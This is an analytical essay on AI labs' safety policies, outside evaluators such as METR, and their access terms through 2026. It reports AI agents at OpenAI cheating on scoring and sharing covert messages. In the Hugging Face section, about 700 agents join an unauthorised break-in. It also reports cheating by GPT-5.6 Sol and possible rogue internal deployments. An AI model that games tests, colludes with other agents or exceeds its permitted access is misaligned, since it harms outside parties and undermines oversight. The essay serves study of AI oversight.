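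Funding an evaluator does not give it access to a lab. OpenAI chose to invite Redwood and could have chosen someone else. Even an evaluator that has enough money to refuse bad terms has leverage only if the lab wants its assessment or the law requires one.

Donors' wealth may also depend on the labs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is therefore coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. A fall in share prices could shrink evaluators' budgets, and a donor who holds shares could lose money when an evaluator finds a serious fault. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

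Evaluators would be safer taking money from donors who have sold their shares or have no say over individual reports. They would also be safer getting several years of funding in advance, since an evaluator waiting for its next payment may hesitate to publish something that would upset the donor.

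## Endorsing labs' safety promises: frontier safety policies from 2023 to 2026

Critics of the 2017 grant thought OpenAI had gained more from Open Philanthropy's approval than from its money. In 2023, two people connected with that grant, Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, helped give labs another kind of approval by developing and publicly recommending frontier safety policies, in which a lab publicly states which model capabilities would trigger which safeguards. The labs got expert advice and some credit for acting responsibly, while the outsiders hoped for safeguards, and eventually laws, that would not otherwise exist.

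### Advice and praise in 2023

Karnofsky worked on the idea with the evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals. Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It credited Christiano and ARC Evals with the framework and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic described its commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

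Christiano publicly supported responsible scaling policies, with reservations. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano argued that they would make effective regulation easier to introduce, but that voluntary action by companies was not enough and that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

Some people willing to advise the labs still disliked the name "responsible scaling policies". In a 2023 dialogue, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, one participant suggested that ARC should have called them "scaling policies" and offered to advise on which ones would be responsible. A lab could then have received advice without having its policy called responsible.

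### How an if-then commitment works

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Karnofsky works through an example. The "if" is a tripwire, a capability that makes a model much more dangerous. The tripwire in his example is the ability to coach someone through making and releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could cause a catastrophe. That person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. The model has reached the tripwire if its advice would give them a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

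The "then" requires the lab to offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and to store the model's weights so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A lab that can't do both must not release or even keep the model. In practice, it would probably have to pause development once it saw that a model was getting close to being able to give such advice.

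It is hard to tell when a model is close. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build a weapon with and without the model's help, but nobody can responsibly run it. Researchers can substitute a harmless organism, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 therefore used tasks that were much easier for the model than the real one, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, so Karnofsky recommends leaving a margin and acting early.

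Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and he wanted regulators to enforce those commitments eventually. Until then, a policy could include an escape clause that released a lab from its promise if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model.

### From one policy to twelve

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

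Four more companies later made the same promise. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 companies had published policies by December 2025. Nine of the policies gave conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published no suitable policy, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Neither had a full policy by mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline.

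*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 published policies and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%, but a company could have scored 54% by copying the best practice of its peers on every point.

### How the promises to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each higher level required stronger safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the models advanced faster than the safeguards.

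Anthropic made smaller changes first. Version 2 of its policy, in October 2024, gave the company more flexibility in testing models and choosing safeguards but kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level did not depend on that kind of theft. It began applying third-level safeguards to a model that same month.

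Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed the pause commitment. It separated what Anthropic planned to do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Question | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What if safeguards are not ready? | Anthropic pauses scaling or delays release | Anthropic reports publicly on its safety goals, but missing one does not trigger a pause |
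| Do rivals' dangerous models matter? | They do not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk | Anthropic may cite them to justify going ahead, but must explain its reasoning |
| When does Anthropic promise to delay? | Whenever its models outgrow its safeguards | For the most capable models, if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched |

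Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and by July it had written in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Outsiders could not easily show that Anthropic had broken this statement of intent.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons in a post announcing the new version. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower studies had not shown that the risk was high. The American government had become less interested in regulating AI. And the strongest safeguards might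 be impossible for one company to implement alone. A RAND study had concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

By then Karnofsky worked at Anthropic, where he had led the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he adds that the old policy discouraged honest risk assessment. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a very costly pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. A condition set by an outsider can create the same pressure if the lab itself assesses whether the condition has been triggered.

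The argument about competition is reasonable, but it could have been made just as well in 2023. METR's original proposal allowed a lab to continue if its rivals did, provided the lab had exhausted the alternatives and openly admitted that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic could have kept its promise and used such a clause when necessary. Karnofsky replies that staff would then have had two incompatible plans, and he doubts the admission would have alarmed anyone.

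OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their promises more conditional. OpenAI's first framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. The second version, from April 2025, instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more to OpenAI's judgement. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind promised that if safeguards were not ready, it would put a model on hold or adopt extra protocols such as earlier warning tests. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers did something similar.

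### What the endorsers did next

No lab seems to have lost a prominent endorser's support over the revisions. Karnofsky, Christiano and METR also do not seem to have said in 2023 that they would withdraw their approval if a lab weakened its policy. In the bargaining model, this means the labs had little reason to think that p, the chance of losing the outsiders' help, was above zero.

Karnofsky defended the change, writing that he had never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone and that he wished the original policy had not given so strong an impression that Anthropic would. His 2024 paper partly supports him, since it recommends escape clauses and describes regulation as the eventual goal. But he was no longer an outsider. One commenter on his post pointed out that he and Anthropic's chief executive both stood to gain financially from the company's success, and Karnofsky is married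 to one of its founders.

METR kept working with Anthropic after version 3 of the company's safety policy took effect, running a three-week test of its internal monitoring the following month, in March 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists successive versions of Anthropic's policy with a warning that including them "should not be considered an endorsement of their substance". The disclaimer probably limits safety-washing, but it also means that METR has no explicit endorsement to withdraw.

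The strongest criticism came from people who had relied on the promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had publicly answered a sceptic by pointing to the pause commitment, printed in bold on the policy's second page. After version 3 appeared, Hubinger said he had only been explaining what the policy said at the time, and that the plan had always depended on governments turning such policies into regulation. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, but an employee who cites a commitment to reassure a sceptic is asking the sceptic to rely on it.

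Another participant in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* told a long-standing critic that the critic's view of these policies had "aged better than mine". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, though he preferred an open admission to a silent breach. Anthropic lost some trust as these individuals changed their opinions. But nobody had promised this reaction in advance, so Anthropic could not have weighed it as a definite consequence.

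### Whether safety help makes labs look safer than they are

The argument that endorsement does harm has four premises. First, most people can't observe how safe a lab is, so they judge by signals such as published policies and expert opinions. Second, looking safe helps a lab attract staff and customers and persuade legislators not to regulate it. Third, a promise about future models improves the lab's reputation immediately, but the lab doesn't have to act on it until later and can revise it before then. Fourth, a better reputation weakens the pressure that would otherwise have made the lab safer. If all four are true, outsiders who help with a policy could make the world more dangerous even when the policy itself does some good.

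The fourth premise matters most, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lab's work carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a policy reduces it to 9%. Suppose also that a law would halve the remaining risk, and that it has a 40% chance of passing without the policy.

| Effect of the endorsed policy on the law | Chance that the law passes | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 40% | 8% |
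| Legislators think the law is unnecessary | 20% | 8.1% |
| The law's prospects do not change | 40% | 7.2% |
| Legislators use the policy as a model | 50% | 6.75% |

The policy does harm only if it lowers the law's chance of passing below about 22%. So people who agree on how much good the policy does inside the lab can still disagree about endorsing it if they expect different reactions from legislators.

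There is some evidence for the first three premises. Anthropic advertised its pause commitment to a government, then dropped it before it ever forced a pause. One commenter said people had chosen jobs partly because of that commitment. Karnofsky agreed this was probably partly true but had seen few specific examples. The critic whose view had "aged better" also argued that the policies diverted effort from campaigning for a slowdown, and estimated that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding went into testing models and designing commitments. Others in the discussion thought that estimate was too high. Karnofsky doubts that a campaign to pause would have succeeded, since governments showed even less interest in pausing AI than in conditional rules.

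Defenders of the policies first cite the changes the policies made inside the labs. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have done this as well without something very like the policy, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He is less sure that it was the best use of their time. One critic estimated that a determined person could still get a particular request past the safeguards in about ten hours, but acknowledged that a British government institute had needed months to find a method that works on many requests. The filters probably deter casual misuse much better than they would deter a serious weapons programme.

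The second reply is that the policies became a model for legislation. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act contain related requirements, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the voluntary policies as a foundation for all three. This is the best evidence against the fourth premise, because governments acted after the labs had made their promises. But legislators might have acted without the policies, perhaps more strictly. Karnofsky concedes that no regulation has come close to requiring pauses or specific, ambitious safeguards. Companies may also promise less if the law requires them to comply with their own frameworks. Anthropic meets these requirements partly through a separate compliance document, so the legal duty may not cover everything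 in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Defenders also worry that if careful experts refused to help, a lab could find someone less demanding to praise its policy. The policy would be worse, and the public might not notice. This is a good reason to keep advising a lab but a weaker one for endorsing its policy, since an adviser can improve a draft without recommending the result. The same worry can also be used to justify staying after almost any retreat from the lab's commitments, and an expert who always stays gives the lab no reason to avoid the next retreat.

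### Public grades

Outside groups can endorse labs through public grades, which they expect to revise. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, has graded leading companies since 2024. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The grades below come from the institute's summary.

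| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

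The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. The institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3 and Google DeepMind to undo its "backsliding". Yet Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place, and received the highest mark of any company for its safety framework. An overall grade combines many kinds of behaviour, so a lab can drop its most important promise and make up for it with, for example, better transparency. A lab can also stay first in a ranking while the whole industry gets worse.

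Graders have an advantage over evaluators who work inside a lab. They rely mostly on public information, so a lab can't stop them by withdrawing access, and they lose little by giving a low mark. This makes the threat of a bad grade credible, much like Project Zero's threat to publish a flaw, though it is less clear that labs mind bad grades very much.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies completed the survey. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that companies had shown little interest at first, but that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". Tegmark has an interest in believing this, and answering a survey is easier than changing a policy. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework, but approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe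 could explain the timing. Last-placed Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. No company is known to have restored a promise to pause because of its grade.

The panel's views may also limit its influence. Several members are well known for their concern about advanced AI, so a company can dismiss a low grade as the opinion of its critics. A good grade from the panel would be more valuable, because few people would suspect the reviewers of being lenient.

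The institute could put more pressure on labs by announcing in advance that, for example, no company can receive more than a C for its safety framework without a binding commitment to delay unsafe models. With such a cap in place, Anthropic would have known before February 2026 that its revision would rule out a B-. That alone would hardly have persuaded the company to risk a pause that could cost it billions of dollars, but it might have won a smaller concession, such as a period of public consultation before the change took effect.

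## Outside evaluators and the terms of their access, 2023 to mid-2026

Unlike the Future of Life Institute's graders, evaluators need a lab's consent to test a model before release or to test one that only the lab's staff use. METR has usually published the terms of its access, so its publications are the best record of how those terms changed.

### Access as a favour in 2023 and 2024

In the first half of 2023, METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude after both labs approached it. All of the work was under non-disclosure agreements. METR explained the following year, in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, that it had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. OpenAI did not let METR test the version of GPT-4 that went on sale. METR also could not fine-tune the model (train it further), which can reveal abilities that ordinary questioning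 misses. Neither lab had formally agreed to consider METR's findings when deciding whether to release its model.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in an AXRP interview, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (July 2024), that METR could ask a lab for permission to publish after finishing its work, but "we have no power to tell them what to do". She said that nobody should count on METR to warn the public about a lab, and that she did not know of any other organisation that could.

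For more than a year after those first tests, METR seems to have had no special access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluations between March 2023 and August 2024. Other evaluators had little more access. As of spring 2024, only one lab was publicly known to have recently given a specialist evaluator a model before release. Google DeepMind had shared one with the UK's AI Safety Institute, but had shared very little. Google DeepMind also paid several outside groups to try a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks. They could turn off its safety filters but could not examine its inner workings.

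The labs and METR explained the shortage differently. Anthropic said that working with METR had required a lot of scientific and engineering support from its staff. METR admitted that it was too small to test every major model at short notice, but thought the labs' reluctance to share was the bigger obstacle. One participant in an online discussion proposed that once ten people at a lab can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. A lab could have publicly promised to follow this rule without waiting for a law, but none is known to have done so.

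It was also unclear what the labs had promised the British government. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, British press releases and Politico reported that leading labs had agreed to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. But the published account of the summit session on safety testing contained no specific commitments, and the labs did not say what they thought they had agreed to. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Without a written promise, nobody could show that a lab had broken one. The institute's American counterpart signed formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the two institutes jointly tested models from both companies later that year.

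### Deeper access in 2025 and early 2026

Between August 2024 and June 2026, METR published ten evaluations in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The most important of the early ones covered GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Barnes told the news site Transformer that OpenAI had given evaluators far more access than usual (*GPT-5 is no slowdown*). OpenAI also answered a new "assurance checklist" about matters that METR could not test itself but that might have changed its conclusions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the checklist made METR more confident in its results.

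OpenAI still reviewed METR's report before publication. When a reader asked about this, Lucas Sato of METR said that METR had removed details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI six days earlier. Sato said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and thought the review was reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

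Three months later OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators had to get written approval before they published anything. OpenAI treated the contract terms, and whatever evaluators discovered by using an unreleased model, as its own confidential information. One extract made an exception for results from a publicly released version. An evaluator with that exception could wait for the release, repeat the test and publish freely. But waiting doesn't help with a model that the lab never releases, and labs may use their most capable models internally for months before selling them.

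Anthropic tried a different arrangement in 2025. It wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage its work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe, and asked METR to review the argument. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the full text, an internal critique by Anthropic staff and sample data from earlier tests, and interviewed key employees. One of its questions was whether anyone at Anthropic had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

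Anthropic also asked METR to say publicly whether the company's redactions were justified. METR thought they were, and persuaded Anthropic to describe in general terms some of the information it had removed. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, and had to assume they were honest. METR's staff acknowledged that the process would not be reliable if a developer tried to game it.

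METR's draft of the review raised 17 minor and six significant problems, but the published version raised nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. METR handled this better the next time, in March 2026, when METR (2026) published one review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 as first received and another of a revised version, and recommended the first review to readers. This let Anthropic correct its mistakes while keeping the original criticisms public.

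For that review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR the five passages it had removed from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts all five redactions, but argues that Anthropic had described its reason for one redaction too narrowly and could have published part of another redacted passage with little downside. METR also marked each criticism that it had dropped or softened because of something Anthropic told it privately, so readers knew where they were relying on METR's word for information they could not check.

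### The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026

METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public report on the industry. METR had argued since January 2025 that testing models just before release was not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. Regular assessments also mean that evaluators do not have to finish their work in the last days before a launch.

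METR carried out the first of these assessments between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and published it in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working through a problem). Each also gave METR confidential information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly its systems were improving.

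METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which parts of its confidential information METR could make public. METR then wrote the joint report, which concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one that was hard to shut down.

Under the new term, no company had the right to approve that last document, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made only minor corrections and additions in response. A company could keep a particular fact out of the report, but it could not stop METR from publishing its overall judgement.

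| Published | Subject | What METR could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 and Claude | Early versions of the models | METR needed the labs' permission |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | The unreleased model, its reasoning and the checklist answers | OpenAI reviewed METR's report |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's report on sabotage | The full report, internal documents and staff interviews | METR could not publish the checklist answers |
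| May 2026 | Four companies' internal AI agents | Their most capable internal models and confidential information | No company could veto the report, but each could withhold its own information |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | The unreleased model, its reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve METR's report |

### What METR conceded

METR agreed that any company could leave the project for any reason before approving the use of its information, and that METR would not tell the public if one did. It disclosed these concessions in a footnote to the report's summary.

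This silent exit could have seriously distorted the report. If six companies joined, METR found grave problems at two, and those two left, the published report would cover four companies and describe no grave problems. A reader would then think that no company had such problems, when a third of those that joined did. The medical editors adopted their registration rule to prevent the same distortion. METR could likewise have named the participants at the start, but some might then have refused to join.

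METR's second concession was to let companies remove or anonymise any of their confidential information. It mentioned these redactions only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it called subjective. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were left out without any note in the text. Anthropic had followed a stricter rule in its own reports, marking every redaction.

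METR also left out some unflattering claims, which it says were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It gave this as an example of how its need for good relations had affected its decisions, which suggests that it might otherwise have kept a few of these claims, although most careful writers would cut a claim that failed both tests. METR also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, so the report would have given little help to a customer or legislator trying to find out which company was most careless.

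METR said it had offered the silent exit and contested relatively few redactions because its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies. It still said that "we stand by our claims and conclusions", and added that later assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

The footnote is unusually candid, and it is the main reason outsiders can judge the arrangement. METR was less forthcoming with its donors. Its *Progress Report March* (2026) calls the report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far, and says the depth of access let METR state its conclusion without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. That may be true of the technical evidence, but the donor update does not mention the silent exit.

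### Who pays METR

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it also refuses donations made by employees of frontier labs or at their direction. The second rule is fairly new. In an earlier fundraising appeal, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR could afford to be stricter after its successful fundraising in 2026.

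METR accepts free use of the labs' models, both for evaluations and for its general research and engineering, and does not count this as funding. But OpenAI lists free model credits, along with direct payment, among the ways it compensates evaluators. By OpenAI's definition, METR accepts compensation, although OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on an evaluator's results. Barnes named free access as one of METR's conflicting incentives.

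Donors could replace part of this benefit by paying for METR to use models that are on sale, but they can't buy it access to models that a lab hasn't released. METR's financial independence therefore lets it turn down a lab's money, but it still depends on the lab for the access it needs most.

Researchers disagree about how large a conflict of interest outside evaluators have. Some think it is much smaller than an employee's, because an outsider with access to a lab's systems owns no shares in the company and has no manager there. Others think most of the conflict remains, because the lab can end the access whenever it likes. The disagreement is partly about human nature, and the evidence so far hasn't settled it.

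Personal ties can also affect independence. Barnes worked at OpenAI until 2022 and, when she left, signed an agreement not to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. She said in 2024 that this had made little practical difference, since METR's confidentiality agreements already covered almost anything she might have wanted to say, and that she had sold all her OpenAI shares the year before. METR's own confidentiality policy, as it described it in February 2026, also restricts what staff can say. They may comment on labs only on the basis of public information, and should avoid sweeping statements about any of them. The policy protects secrets that METR has promised to keep, but it also prevents some of the people who know most about the labs from speaking freely about them.

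### Whether patience won better terms

METR's history can be read as a success for patient cooperation. It accepted poor terms in 2023, did useful work, earned the labs' trust and got better terms each time. In three years it went from testing an early GPT-4 under a confidentiality agreement to publishing a report that four companies could not veto. Google and Meta had not appeared in its earlier list of partnerships. METR ran a second round of assessments between August and October 2026, and now also names Amazon among the companies that have taken part in such pilots.

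The next evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fits this account less well. METR published its findings in June 2026, a month after the joint report. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR (2026) pointed out that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and leave METR's conclusions alone. METR reported that OpenAI kept to this. But this promise, like the one about FrontierMath, was unwritten, and such promises are most likely to be broken when keeping them would hurt the company that made them.

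OpenAI kept part of the earlier arrangement by updating its answers to the questionnaire from the joint report. METR therefore kept some of the access it had gained, but not the freedom to publish. The terms may have differed because a bad report on a single model at its launch could cost OpenAI sales, while an assessment of four companies spreads any embarrassment among them and isn't tied to a product.

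METR's growing reputation could also explain the better terms, even if patience played no part. Its estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete had become famous, and Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes its chart of them as the most closely watched metric in AI. In the bargaining model's terms, METR's cooperation had become both more valuable to the labs and harder to replace. Years of cooperation helped METR build this reputation, but it could have built much of it by testing public models, as it did with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. New laws in California, New York and Europe also gave labs a reason to practise being assessed.

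METR does not seem to have publicly told any lab that it would stop testing unless it got a particular term, so its record does not show whether a firmer approach would have worked faster or ended its access. It also does not seem to have made its help depend on how a lab behaved. It recommended changes, such as better tracking of incidents, and left the decision to the lab.

### Whether dependence held METR back

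The main evidence that dependence limited METR's demands is METR's own footnote, which is good evidence because METR had no reason to exaggerate the problem. A reader who commented on the summary concluded that METR needs its relationship with the companies more than they need its evaluations. This was probably true of any single company but less clearly true of the four together, since a lab that stayed out while its rivals took part would have looked as if it had something to hide. The silent exit reduced METR's leverage, because a company that left could hope that nobody would notice.

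METR's published criticism is the best evidence on the other side. On 8 May 2026, while it was preparing the joint report, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and said the evidence in Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was just as direct about GPT-5.6 Sol, even though OpenAI had the power to object. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way, and said this left it without a reliable measure of the model's abilities.

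Depending on labs for access did not stop METR from criticizing them. But in all three of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports up to May 2026, METR agreed with the company's overall conclusion that the risk was low or very low. Criticizing a lab's argument for a conclusion you share is much easier than telling the lab that its model is too dangerous to use, and METR has not yet had to do the latter while relying on the same lab for access to its next model.

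Dependence seems to have weakened the rules of the process, including the exit option and the notes on redactions, more than it changed the main findings. That is still a serious limitation, because outsiders use those rules to decide whether to believe the findings. Publishing further reports may reduce the problem somewhat. Readers of the first report could not tell whether a fifth company had joined and then left, but if one of the four companies is missing from the second, journalists will ask why, even if the contract requires silence.

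### What METR has said about legislation

Barnes thought in 2024 that METR could not provide real oversight until labs were obliged to give it access, whether by voluntary commitment, industry standard or law. METR said that year that its decision to expand into formal evaluations would depend partly on whether governments required labs to cooperate.

METR has not rushed to formalise the relationship, however. In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, it welcomed the chance to try out methods "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". The two positions are compatible if informal trials come first and help legislators write a workable rule. But the trials also let labs cite outside evaluation as proof that no law is needed, a danger critics also saw in voluntary safety policies. METR tries to reduce this danger by stating in its reports that the public should not treat them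 as robust oversight.

METR doesn't campaign for laws as an advocacy group would. Barnes compared its role in 2024 to measuring the air quality in a chicken barn rather than writing angry letters about the farm. Others have used its measurements to make the political argument. Secure AI Now responded to the joint report by urging Congress to require outside evaluation. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about incidents involving AI agents.

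A legal duty would help evaluators most with the labs least willing to cooperate, since a voluntary project reaches only companies that choose to join. But Barnes said meaningful oversight requires both enough access for a proper evaluation and permission to disclose something about the results. A law that only required labs to hire an outside evaluator would leave both to the contract, and the lab could still insist on approving the report.

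## The embedded evaluator agreements of autumn 2026

In June 2026, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's agents later broke into another company's computers. By mid-November, OpenAI had agreed to let people from four outside organisations work inside the company. Anthropic had gone further and given six METR employees access close to that of its own staff, which makes them embedded evaluators in the full sense.

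### The Hugging Face break-in and METR's investigation

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, when agents in training that were supposed to work alone discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. In July OpenAI tested several models on very hard hacking exercises, and agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

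The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a test of finished products would not have included it. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using the message board, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know the board existed.

By the end of July, Fortune (2026) was reporting heavy pressure on OpenAI from security researchers, executives and much of the AI industry to share what it had learned. METR published a proposal on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. As The Decoder describes the proposal, AI companies would log incidents of this kind and open the most serious ones to a deeper investigation of what had motivated the agents. Six of the seven questions METR and OpenAI agreed on closely resembled METR's own. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the exercises themselves had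 contributed to the misbehaviour.

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher working for METR then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the exercises were scored. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, partly to help the others.

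OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's response. The investigators could not question the main model, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using it too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained over 100. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing.

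METR had agreed at the start that it could describe the scope and terms of the work. This probably helped it get better evidence, because a lab has a reason to share more when it knows an evaluator will publicly list what it was not shown. On the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. METR noted in its second draft that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

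Nobody could read the larger set in six days, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis had misled it.

METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had influenced how it drafted, edited and redacted the report. It stood by its conclusions, as it had after a similar admission in May.

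### The September promises

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier lab to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and said Anthropic would do this whether or not others followed. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported embedding outsiders.

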